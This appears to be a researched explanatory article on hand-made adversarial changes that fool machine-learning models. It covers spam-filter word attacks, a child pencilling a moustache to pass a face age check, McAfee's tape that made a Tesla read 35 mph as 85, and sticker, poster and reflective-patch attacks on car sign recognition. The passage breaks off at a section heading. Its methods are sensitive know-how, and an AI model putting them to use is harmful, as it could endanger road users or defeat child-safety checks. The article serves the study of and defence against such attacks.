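# Hand-made changes to inputs that fool machine-learning models

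## What manual modification is and how an attacker goes about it

A machine-learning model uses patterns learned from training examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or an email, into an answer. Manual modification means changing an input by hand so that the model gets it wrong. Attackers use ordinary means, such as tape, a pen, a pasted picture, or a few extra words. The attacker knows or suspects which part of the input the model relies on, changes that part, and keeps testing until the model makes a mistake.

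Some online age checks estimate a user's age from a picture of their face. In Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a report on British families, a mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check had then passed him as 15. He didn't need to know how the software worked, only to guess that facial hair makes a face look older. This is one parent's account, and few children go to such trouble. The report surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, and Fortune (2026) reported that the most common way around an age check was to enter a false birthday (13%).

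Measurements support the guess. In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles to 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21, then ran the results through eight age-estimation models. A beard alone changed between 28% and 69% of "under 18" verdicts to "18 or over", depending on the model. All four changes together changed 83% of these verdicts on the weakest model and raised the average estimate by 7.7 years. However, a generated full beard is much more convincing than one drawn on skin with a pencil. Makeup changed 29% to 49% of verdicts but barely moved the average estimate, which suggests that the models' estimates for many of those faces were already close to 18.

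### The ATLAS entry and the three other routes

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. *ATLAS* (2026) places Manual Modification under a broader technique, Craft Adversarial Data, which covers any input that an attacker has modified to produce a desired effect in a model, such as a wrong label, a missed object or wasted energy. Attackers usually keep the change small or confine it to one area so that a person still reads the input correctly, though MITRE does not require this. In ATLAS's definition of Manual Modification, attackers use what they know of the model to alter the parts of the data that "they suspect helps the model in performing its task", and proceed by trial and error until they have an input that works.

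ATLAS lists three other ways to change an input so that it fools a model, and in all of them an algorithm computes the change.

White-box optimisation requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its list of possible answers. The algorithm typically follows the model's gradients, which show how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the score of a particular answer. MITRE rates examples made this way as the most effective against that model.

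Black-box optimisation needs only the model's outputs. The algorithm sends a query, adjusts the input based on the output, and repeats. This takes more queries than white-box optimisation, which uses the model's internals, and generally works less well. The owner of the service may also be monitoring the traffic.

In black-box transfer, the attacker runs the white-box method on a surrogate model (MITRE calls it a "proxy model") that resembles the target and that the attacker can inspect. The attacker then tries the finished example on the target. The example transfers if it also fools the target, and its success depends on how similar the two models are.

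A fifth sub-entry, Insert Backdoor Trigger, applies only to a model that the attacker has already tampered with, and falls outside this subject.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades Manual Modification as "Realized", and the catalogue records a phishing incident that involved altered logos. The three computed routes are graded "Demonstrated". The grade does not measure how often an attack happens or how reliably it works. It can also change quickly, because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

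The four routes overlap. The three computed ones differ in the attacker's access to the model, and the taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise has headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability. In manual modification, a person rather than an algorithm designs the change. An attacker with complete access to a model can still design an alteration by eye, and several of the best-known cases combine handwork with computation.

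### The problem stated formally

Let f be the model, x an input and y its true label, and suppose that the model gets the unaltered input right, so that f(x) = y. Let A be the set of edits that a person can make. For an edit a in A, a(x) is the altered input. The attacker looks for an edit such that

f(a(x)) ≠ y,

which is an untargeted attack, since any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one chosen wrong answer t, and the condition becomes

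f(a(x)) = t.

If a model has only two possible answers, such as "under 18" and "18 or over", the two conditions are the same. An altered input a(x) that meets either condition is an adversarial example, and usually a person looking at it would still answer y.

Manual and computed modifications differ in A, the set of edits the attacker can make. A computed perturbation typically has the form x + δ, where δ holds a separate adjustment for every pixel and the attacker limits only the overall size of δ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an algorithm may change all of them. A person with a roll of tape chooses a place, a length, an angle and perhaps a colour. Having so few choices makes it practical to search by trial and error, using only the model's outputs and no gradients, but it also means that A may contain no edit that works.

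Edits also have drawbacks for the attacker. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early formal treatment in which the attacker looks for the edit with the smallest drawbacks that still changes the classification, and makes it only if the benefit of the deception outweighs them. In the paper's example, a sender of junk email will not rewrite a message so heavily that it stops selling the product. The same limit applies to physical objects. Painting over a whole road sign will stop a camera from recognising it, but drivers will also notice the change.

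Most alterations in this field are patches, which are visible changes confined to one region of an object or image, such as a strip of tape on a speed limit sign. In a typographic attack, the patch consists of written words, and the model responds to the words instead of the object that carries them. A classifier gives one label to a whole input, while a detector also reports where each object is, so a detector can fail in two more ways. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.

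Researchers usually measure all these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the altered input produces the intended error. The meaning of this rate depends on what the experimenters count as a trial. Shen and colleagues, for instance, counted only photographs of people whom a model had judged to be under 18 before the change, some of whom could really have been between 18 and 21.

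### Origins in junk email

Spammers were changing emails by hand to fool filters long before anyone changed road signs to fool image classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues described in 2004 how spammers got past filters by inserting "non-spam" words and breaking up incriminating words with punctuation. When filter makers caught up, the spammers switched to new tricks.

The filters of that time were simple enough to show exactly why the added words worked. A naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, gives a message the score

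log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)],

where each xᵢ is a feature of the message, such as the presence of a certain word, and P(xᵢ | spam) is how often that feature occurs in spam. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word that is commoner in legitimate mail than in spam contributes a negative number. Enough of these words pull the total below the threshold, and the sales pitch stays as it was.

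In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. Both filters add up weights and compare the sum with a threshold, but they set the weights by different methods. Lowd and Meek trained them on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already stuffed so much of their mail with random words. Common English words helped, but most lists of them required about a thousand words or more. Words that are frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked better. With these, the attacker needed as few as 112 words against one filter and 149 against the other, without sending a single test message. However, those two results came from different bodies of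 text, and an attacker who gets no feedback cannot tell which source to use. Words drawn from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, but the attacker needed 735 of them against the maximum entropy filter.

Feedback made the lists far shorter, at the price of many test messages:

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
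| Tests words until enough helpful ones turn up | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Tests for the most helpful words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but easier to defeat once the attacker could run tests. A few of its features carried very large weights, so a handful of well-chosen words could defeat it. Running tens of thousands of tests takes a program, but even the middle row shows how much testing improves an informed guess.

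Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. After the researchers retrained them on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the simulated attacker kept using the old word lists, and the researchers acknowledged that the defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

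### The working loop

An attacker who works by hand repeats the same steps for any kind of input. The attacker guesses which feature the model relies on, such as the outline of a digit, the colour of a logo or hair on an upper lip, then alters it and tests the result. If the model's answer does not change, the guess was wrong or the alteration was too weak, and the attacker tries another alteration. Once the answer changes, the attacker removes any parts of the alteration that aren't needed to cause the error, because a smaller change takes less effort and attracts less attention.

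Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, formalize this loop for spam filters. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, then changes the blocked message into the other, one feature at a time, until the filter lets it through. The last feature changed must affect the filter's decision. With n features, finding it takes at most n tests. To trim the changes, the attacker starts from a version that gets through and repeatedly undoes one change, or replaces two with a different one, as long as the message still gets through. If every feature is simply present or absent and the attacker considers all changes equally undesirable, the final message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes.

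That guarantee holds for filters that add up separate weights. Image models combine their inputs in more complex ways, so two pieces of tape may fool a model together when neither does alone, and an attacker who tests them one at a time will discard both. Through trial and error on an image model, an attacker can confirm that an alteration works but not that it is the smallest one that would.

MITRE notes in ATLAS that an attacker can test an alteration on an offline copy of the model, where nobody is watching, and put it into the physical world later. An alteration that passes may work against many devices that run the same model. But testing the model alone leaves out the camera and everything the product does with the model's output. Some cars, for example, use spatial memorisation, which means they remember a detected sign until they have passed its position, so an error in a single video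 frame may not determine what the car does.

### Where the guess comes from

The attacker's guess often comes from general knowledge, as it did for the boy with the eyebrow pencil, but product documents can help refine it. MITRE's entry on searching a victim's own websites lists Manual Modification among the attacks that such details help to tailor. Research papers or company blogs may also reveal the model's architecture. An attacker can also learn by using the product and watching its outputs, which are more informative if they include a confidence score as well as a verdict.

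An attacker can go further and reverse-engineer the product's software to recover the model or the code around it, which gives white-box access to something the maker never published. If that is impossible, the attacker can study a surrogate model instead to see which parts of an input affect its output. The surrogate may be a similar model the attacker downloads, one trained on similar data, or a copy trained on the target's answers to many queries.

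These sources are not equally reliable. Intuition about what a model relies on is often wrong, as it was with the random dictionary words. With a surrogate, an attacker can measure instead of guessing, but the measurements are useful only to the extent that the surrogate resembles the target model.

### Three degrees of handwork

People call very different procedures hand-made. In the purest case, a person designs the whole alteration and uses a computer, if at all, only to test it. Examples include the pencilled moustache and the words that spammers picked by guesswork.

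An attacker may also compute an alteration and then simplify it by hand. For example, an optimisation algorithm produces a mottled sticker that makes a classifier fail. The attacker notices that one dark bar in the pattern seems to cause most of the effect, discards the rest and tests the bar alone. The idea for the bar came from the algorithm, even though the final object looks like something anyone could have thought of.

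An algorithm can also design a change that a person then makes by hand. The algorithm searches only among shapes that a person can reproduce, such as a few straight lines, and someone copies the result with a pen or tape. The design must still work despite small copying errors.

How much of the work was done by hand determines what a successful experiment shows about the danger. Anyone with the same hunch and a way to test it could make a change that a person designed unaided. But a change that began as a computation first required a model to compute on, even if the final result is a strip of black tape.

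## Tape on a speed limit sign, 2020

In February 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make a Tesla's camera read the limit as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control, the car began accelerating towards 85. McAfee arrived at this simple change after 18 months of work that started with computed perturbations.

### From computed stickers to one strip

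Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi described the project in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), where ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems. They began by repeating published attacks on classifiers that recognise road signs. Fortune's *Researchers show how simple stickers could trick self driving cars* (2017) had covered one of these attacks, in which four carefully placed rectangular stickers made a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

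McAfee trained its own classifier and fed it webcam images. According to Information Age's *How to hack a self driving car*, the researchers first found digital changes that caused errors, then reproduced them as stickers on a sign. One set of stickers, with specially chosen colours, sizes and positions, made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane". Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs automatically, so the team switched to speed limit signs, which some cars did use.

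The webcam classifier still recognised a speed limit sign when the researchers covered part of it or put stickers on it at random, but stickers in certain places made it read 35 as 45. The random stickers served as a control, showing that the error depended on where the stickers were, not just on the sign being partly covered. One of the attacks on the 35 mph sign also worked on three widely used image classifiers.

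The team then tried the stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both had a camera with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, an Israeli company that Intel owned. McAfee could not see inside Mobileye's software, so this was a black-box test of stickers developed on a surrogate model. The stickers worked almost immediately, but the Mobileye camera read the sign as 85, whereas the lab examples that McAfee published had produced 45, so the specific wrong answer apparently did not transfer. McAfee calls the result a targeted misclassification, although nothing in its account suggests that anyone chose 85 in advance.

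Next the researchers removed stickers to find the point at which the camera would read the sign correctly again. It kept reading 85 as they went from four stickers down to a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

The strip did not work every time. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reported that McAfee ran 125 trials on the Model X over four days with various arrangements of stickers. The camera read 85 in 25 of the 43 trials that used the single strip, a success rate of 58%. Even if the trials were independent, there were so few that the true rate could only be placed between about 43% and 72%. The rate could also differ on other cars and roads.

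### From the camera to the accelerator

A misread sign can cause harm only if the car acts on the reading. The McAfee team learned from an owners' forum that Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, might take its speed from road signs. Through a Tesla software notice, they found that the link was Speed Assist, which Tesla had introduced in 2014. It determined the speed limit and let the driver adopt that limit as the cruising speed.

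*Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, a page of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, explains how the driver engages cruise control. Beforehand, the instrument panel shows, in grey, the speed the car will adopt. Pulling the lever towards the driver engages cruise control at the detected speed limit. The speed then turns blue on the panel, and the car holds it unless a slower vehicle is in front.

In McAfee's demonstration, the camera misread the sign and 85 appeared on the display. The driver then double-tapped the lever, which set the cruising speed to 85, and the car accelerated. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that once the camera misread the sign, the cruise control used the wrong speed every time. The uncertain steps were therefore whether the camera would misread the sign and whether the driver would double-tap the lever.

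The driver had to engage cruise control after the camera had misread the sign, and McAfee thought that the attack worked only on the first version of the feature. Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) reported that Povolny could not explain why this order was necessary, because the system was proprietary. On this account, passing the altered sign would not have made a car already cruising at 35 speed up.

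Some press coverage left out these details. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars had sped up by 50 mph. In the published video, the car never reached 85 mph because the driver braked at about 50. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, pointed out that the tape could not have made the car drive into stopped traffic, because the cruise control also responded to vehicles ahead.

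### How much of it was handwork

An algorithm supplied the first stickers, and the researchers simplified them by hand into the strip, removing one at a time and testing as they went. Lowd and Meek described the same trimming step for spam filters. At this stage the researchers had no gradients from Mobileye's model and needed only the number on the car's display.

Someone with access to the right car could probably have skipped the computation. A person looking for the digit most like a 3 will soon think of an 8, and tape is an obvious way to make the 3 look more like one. But someone who tried this first on McAfee's webcam classifier might well have given up. McAfee wrote that the four stickers sat in the only locations that could confuse the webcam, so a single strip would presumably have failed there. The surrogate was harder to fool than the product it stood in for, so testing on a surrogate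 can lead an attacker to discard an alteration that would have worked on the real target.

A person can also see why the strip might work, which is not true of most computed patterns. An 8 looks like a 3 with its left side closed. The tape extends the middle bar of the 3 into the open side, leaving two smaller gaps where an 8 would have curves. A person can see these gaps up close, but they may almost disappear in a camera image of a distant sign, where the digit covers few pixels. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing how Mobileye's software reads digits.

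If this is right, the trick depends heavily on the digit. Tape across a 3 makes it look something like an 8, but tape in the same place on a 45 mph sign would hardly make the 4 look like an 8.

### How far the danger extended

Tesla installed the camera from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 of the company's cars were vulnerable. Other manufacturers also used the EyeQ3, but Stumpf found no sign that anyone had repeated the test on their vehicles. Much of the coverage cited a figure of 40 million vehicles, which came from McAfee's description of Mobileye's camera system in general and is not a count of cars that the tape would fool.

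McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape did not fool it, though McAfee described this testing as very limited. The result is weak evidence that the newer camera resists such changes in general, because the tape was tuned to an older camera and the researchers did not look for a strip or sticker suited to the newer one.

Neither company planned to fix the older system when McAfee reported the problem in autumn 2019. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye's cameras and, as far as McAfee could tell, did not read speed limit signs at all. Speed Assist soon began using the cars' own cameras to detect the signs, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.40.3*. In October 2020, Loveday's *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* reported that a British YouTube channel had changed a Model 3's speed limit with counterfeit signs. Reading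 a counterfeit sign correctly is not a recognition error, but the episode shows that accurate reading does not protect a car from a false sign.

McAfee called the work "highly academic". In an interview for *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), Povolny called it "quite improbable" that attackers would use the method before truly autonomous vehicles existed. In the cars McAfee tested, a driver had to pull the lever, could see an implausible 85 on the display, and could brake.

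Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, was more worried. She told Beene that attacks of this kind are dangerous because the attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings, not its systems. She was talking about how easy such an attack is to attempt, and Povolny about whether it would do harm, so both can be right. Povolny's condition has since been met. By March 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than 150,000 rides a week, according to UC Irvine (2025), whose researchers had tested stickers on newer production cars. McAfee's results do not show that tape would affect a driverless taxi, but if it did, there would be no driver to notice that 85 was clearly wrong.

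### Whether the sign would fool a person too

A Mobileye spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not consider McAfee's test an adversarial attack, because the altered signs "can confuse a human eye". The spokesperson added that regulators set the lettering on road signs, so driver-assistance systems concentrate on harder problems. Mobileye had built this system to support a human driver, and autonomous cars would check their cameras against other data, such as maps compiled from many vehicles.

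The first part of this objection is about what counts as an adversarial example. If most drivers would also read 85, the camera has made the same mistake as a person, and McAfee has just produced an ambiguous sign. Gizmodo thought this might be true of the larger stickers, which partly hid the 3, but not necessarily of the tape. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* insisted that no sober, sighted person would read the taped sign as anything but 35.

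McAfee's researchers wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person who misread the sign as 85 would not notice an alteration either. To answer Mobileye, McAfee would have had to show drivers the sign for a second or so, at realistic distances, and count how many read 35. Its report describes no such test. The sign plainly still reads 35 in a clear photograph, which favours McAfee, but drivers have less time to read a sign than someone looking at a photograph.

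Even if some drivers misread the digit, few would act on it. As Jalopnik observed, a driver who saw a real 85 mph sign on a busy city street would suspect a mistake. The Tesla's cruise control accepted the number without checking whether it was plausible. Mobileye's proposal to compare camera readings with maps would add such a check, which would help whether or not people can misread the sign. The company's objection therefore matters more for what to call McAfee's result than for how to prevent the error.

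Mobileye's remark that it had designed the camera to support human drivers is more persuasive. On that view, the driver makes the final check, and the driver in McAfee's test did brake. However, Tesla let the driver adopt the camera's reading by pulling a lever, and the reading then controlled the car's speed until the driver intervened.

### Plain stickers on other signs

McAfee's strip worked on one digit. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, asked whether a plain black or white rectangle could fool a model when placed at the same position on any sign. Researchers call a single change that works on many inputs a universal perturbation. An attacker who had one would not need to study each sign separately.

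Etim and Szefer took Street View images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, and edited them digitally. Their target was LISA-CNN, a small neural network for recognising American road signs. They first found the area that all three signs had in common, then tried rectangles throughout it, with sides from 5% to 50% of the sign's size. For each size and colour, the program chose the position p with the highest average score

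C(p) = [c₁(p) + c₂(p) + c₃(p)] / 3,

where cᵢ(p) is the model's confidence in a wrong label for sign i. The published averages imply that a sign which the model still read correctly counted as zero.

The best results for four of the six sticker combinations were as follows, with the model's confidence in its answer:

| Stickers | Stop sign | Yield sign | Merge sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop, 85% | Yield, 89% | Merge, 77% |
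| One black | Pedestrian crossing, 87% | Pedestrian crossing, 65% | Pedestrian crossing, 88% |
| One white | Speed limit 25, 38% | Still read as yield | Pedestrian crossing, 90% |
| Two black | Pedestrian crossing, 61% | Pedestrian crossing, 55% | Pedestrian crossing, 75% |
| Two white | Pedestrian crossing, 26% | Still read as yield | Pedestrian crossing, 92% |

Across all six combinations, the model misclassified the signs in 16 of 18 cases, 15 of them as "pedestrian crossing". Etim and Szefer could not explain why that label was so common.

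These stickers are plain, like McAfee's tape, but otherwise have little in common with it. The best single black sticker had sides of 40% and 50% of the sign's size, and the model's confidence in its wrong answers generally rose as black stickers grew. This suggests the sticker worked mainly by hiding the sign, whereas the tape added a stroke that made one digit resemble another. Thin black strips most resemble the tape, but Etim and Szefer report no success with single black stickers that had a side of only 5%.

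The study is also too small to support the claim that such stickers work on any street sign. It used one image of each of three signs and one model. More seriously, the program picked the best position using the same three images on which the researchers reported success. Some position will often work on three given images by chance, so a fair test would choose the position first and then try it on signs not used in the search. The researchers also didn't print the stickers or photograph them on a real sign.

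A black rectangle is easy to cut out and stick on, but finding where to put it took a computer and unlimited queries to the model. Etim and Szefer assumed an attacker with black-box access, and their program tested 100 combinations of width and height for each colour, at many positions, which is more than a person could do by hand.

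## Computed sign stickers tested on four production cars

McAfee had tried its tape on two Teslas with the same type of camera, which left open how other cars would behave. Most researchers in the field tested their stickers only on models they had trained or downloaded, never on a production car, and often reported high success rates. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published stickers on four cars sold in the United States, and nearly all the stickers failed.

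### The test

The researchers chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, because they had already hidden signs from unfamiliar models in physical tests and so had the best chance against a car. All three use computed perturbations rather than hand-made changes.

Wang and colleagues computed the stickers using two standard object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as surrogates. YOLO v5 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first picks out regions likely to contain objects and then labels them.

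The researchers put the stickers on a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, but published a list of five, including one they had not tested, to protect the manufacturers. They drove each car towards the altered sign at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each setup, and watched the car's display. The attack counted as a success unless the correct sign appeared, so a wrong speed limit would have counted the same as a blank display.

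The tests covered only 30 of the 48 possible combinations of three methods, two surrogates, two signs and four cars, presumably because not every car recognised both kinds of sign.

### The result

Wang and colleagues found that the car displayed the right sign in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both targeting one car's STOP sign detection, fooled the car in all three runs. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

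Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of any single combination. A sticker as reliable as McAfee's tape, which worked in 58% of trials, would still fail three times in a row about 7% of the time, and one that works only 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. But chance can hardly explain 28 failures out of 30, so the low overall success rate is much more certain than the result for any one car.

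The comparison with 51.6% is less straightforward because the older papers mostly tested research models and counted the video frames in which the model erred, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. The change in counting could account for part of the drop, and the researchers' later analysis suggests that it accounts for a large part.

The two attacks that succeeded worked more reliably on that car's STOP sign detection than they usually had on research models, even though nobody had designed them for that car. Wang and colleagues write that attacks can be highly reliable against certain commercial systems, but that this ability does not generalise. FTE's designers had earlier reported success against a commercial car, but it also failed on most of the cars in the new test. These stickers would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted to affect traffic in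 general, but someone interested in a particular model of car, who could borrow one to test on, might have found a sticker that worked.

### Signs that the car keeps in memory

While looking for the reason for so many failures, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars used spatial memorisation, so they did not depend on a continuous view of the sign. The researchers showed a car a STOP sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign's type and position in memory.

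The design makes sense for ordinary driving, where a lorry or a tree can block a sign the camera has already read. It also means one correct reading can defeat a hiding attack, however well the sticker works afterwards.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical approach to a sign. Suppose a sticker always hides the sign in the second half of the approach but never in the first. Its average success rate is 50%, but the attack always fails because the car detects the sign in the first half and stores it. Now suppose a poster makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, again always in the second half and never in the first. Its average success rate is also 50%, but the attack always succeeds because the car stores the false sign.

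### The arithmetic of one reading

A simplified model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the car has n chances to read the sign as it approaches, one reading is enough for the car to store the sign, and the attack succeeds independently at each chance with probability p.

A hiding attack has to succeed every time:

P(sign stays hidden) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

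P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten chances, the results are as follows:

| Success at each chance (p) | Hiding attack, n = 10 | Appearing attack, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A sticker that hides a real sign from the camera 90% of the time would do very well in a frame-by-frame test, but it keeps the sign out of the car's memory only about 35% of the time. The camera still has a 10% chance of reading the sign at each opportunity, which is enough for the car to store it the other 65% of the time. A fake sign that the camera reads 10% of the time is stored at the same rate.

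The number of chances, n, depends on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues model each chance as a stretch of road of length v × t, where v is the speed and t is the shortest time in which the car can store a sign. If the camera can read the sign from a distance d, n is roughly d / (v × t).

If d is 30 metres and t is one second, which was long enough in the experiment with the hidden STOP sign, the car has about 13 chances at 5 mph and about two at 35 mph. A sticker with p = 90% would then stay effective through the whole approach 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% of the time at 35 mph. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the stickers were especially likely to fail at 5 mph and might have done better than 6.67% at normal speeds.

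### Where the simple model breaks down

The chances on a real approach are not independent, because consecutive video frames look almost alike. A sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, a condition that stays the same throughout the approach, such as the angle of the sun, determines the result in every frame. The ten chances then amount to one, and a hiding attack with p = 90% succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%.

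Success also varies with distance, which usually hurts a hiding attack. A sticker that always works at nine of ten distances and never at the tenth averages 90% success, but the car always detects the sign. The same variation helps an appearing attack, because if a poster always works at just one distance in ten, the car still stores a false sign in memory every time.

Detection rates can vary widely with distance, which a single average hides. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, filmed a fake STOP sign at distances of up to 30 metres. One detector, YOLO v4, had an average detection rate of 64%, but it detected a STOP sign in every frame taken from less than 10 metres away and in only 17% of those taken from 25 to 30 metres.

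Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of the calculation to earlier research. In one white-box comparison, the success rate fell from about 56% to about 7% when they accounted for the car's memory. One improvement to an attack had seemed to raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, but under the fuller calculation it added only about one.

They call memorisation one potential major factor in the failures on real cars. Another is that the stickers may not transfer to the cars' models. Ma and colleagues tested a SIB pattern designed to make detectors report a STOP sign. It worked in 98.6% of simulated scenes on YOLO v3, the model its designers had used, but in an average of only 5% on seven other detectors. A car with no memory would also have failed to respond to a pattern like that most of the time. To separate the two causes, the researchers would need a car whose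 memory they could switch off.

### What this implies for a sign that the car misreads

McAfee's tape replaced a correct reading of a sign with a wrong one, rather than hiding a sign or making the car detect one that wasn't there. How spatial memorisation affects this kind of change depends on what the car does with two conflicting readings of the same sign. What follows is inferred from the simple model, not measured.

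The same piece of tape could rarely work on one car and almost always work on another, even if both cameras misread it equally often, because the cars may combine repeated readings differently. Suppose the camera has ten chances to read the altered sign, and each time it has a 60% chance of reading 85, a 20% chance of correctly reading 35, and a 20% chance of reading nothing. If one correct reading overrules any number of wrong ones, the attack works only if the camera never reads 35, which happens in about 11% of approaches. If one wrong reading is enough, the attack almost always works. If the car keeps either its first reading or its most recent one, the chance that it ends up with 85 is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

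On a real road, the first and last readings differ because the sign looks larger and sharper as the car approaches. McAfee's strip probably works best from far away. If so, a car that updates its reading would tend to correct the error before reaching the sign, but one that keeps its first reading would not.

Unlike a hiding sticker, which has to work at every distance, a hand-made change of this kind may only need to work at the moment that counts for the particular car. Trial and error on the car itself reveals this, but tests on photographs do not. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the car's memory, because the display shows only the final result.

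### Later tests on production cars

In a study published in November 2025, Ma and colleagues had much more success with production cars than Wang and colleagues had. They attempted an appearing attack, which the arithmetic makes easier. Their method, DiffSign, uses a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. An algorithm adjusts the picture until YOLO v5 reports a chosen traffic sign, while a second objective keeps out features that would let a person recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP". The finished picture may contain a ghost or a panda instead.

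The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each scenario. They placed the posters in front of the car or off to the side. A person in the back seat watched the displays for a 5 km/h speed limit or, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" warning. After each pass, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear so that a success could not carry over into the next run. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

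Only 21% of the 121 people the researchers asked thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. The tests covered only two cars and two types of sign, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why their pictures transfer so well.

Their other results show that one reading of a false STOP sign is enough only if it enters the car's memory early enough for the car to brake. In a driving simulator, a DiffSign picture made the car stop in all ten runs, whereas a SIB pattern never did. The simulated car recognised the SIB pattern only at short range, too late to affect its decision.

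When the researchers removed the word from their STOP sign pictures, only 19% of people still recognised a STOP sign, but the detector did 82% of the time. Removing the octagonal shape or the red colour lowered the detector's rate further, to 62% and 69% respectively. This suggests that the detector relies less on the text than people do. Someone could use this to design a fake sign by hand, such as a red octagon with a different word on it, but without computation the sign might rarely fool a detector. Pictures from an earlier method, which used a similar description without optimising against a detector, fooled eight detectors only 15% of the time on average, compared with 83% for DiffSign.

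Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Trapped by Their Own Light*, tried the harder task of making a car miss or misread a real sign. They used patches of retroreflective sheeting, the material that makes road signs shine in headlights. A patch in the same colour as the sign is hard to notice by day, but at night headlights make it look quite different from the surface around it. The patches worked at least 60% of the time on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note.

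That is far above the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured, but they worked in very different conditions, in bright sunlight of at least 25,000 lux. When Tsuruoka and colleagues tested a patch on a STOP sign against a research model at dusk, the patch succeeded 42% of the time at 1,170 lux and every time at 530 lux. Darkness may also help a hiding attack work throughout the car's approach. The headlights that the camera needs to see the sign also light up the patch, so the car may get few clear views of the unaltered sign. Tsuruoka and colleagues did not test this explanation on the two cars.

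The patches are plain rectangles that anyone could cut out, much like the black and white ones that Etim and Szefer tried on edited images, but it is hard to know where to put them. Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated the sign, the sheeting and the headlights, and had an algorithm choose each patch's position and size. As a control, they placed patches of random size at random positions. The random patches succeeded at most 24% of the time on any of the research models, while the optimised ones succeeded at least 80% of the time on most models. A person working by hand would therefore need either a good idea of where to place the patches or many night-time tests.

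### Tests that stop at a photograph

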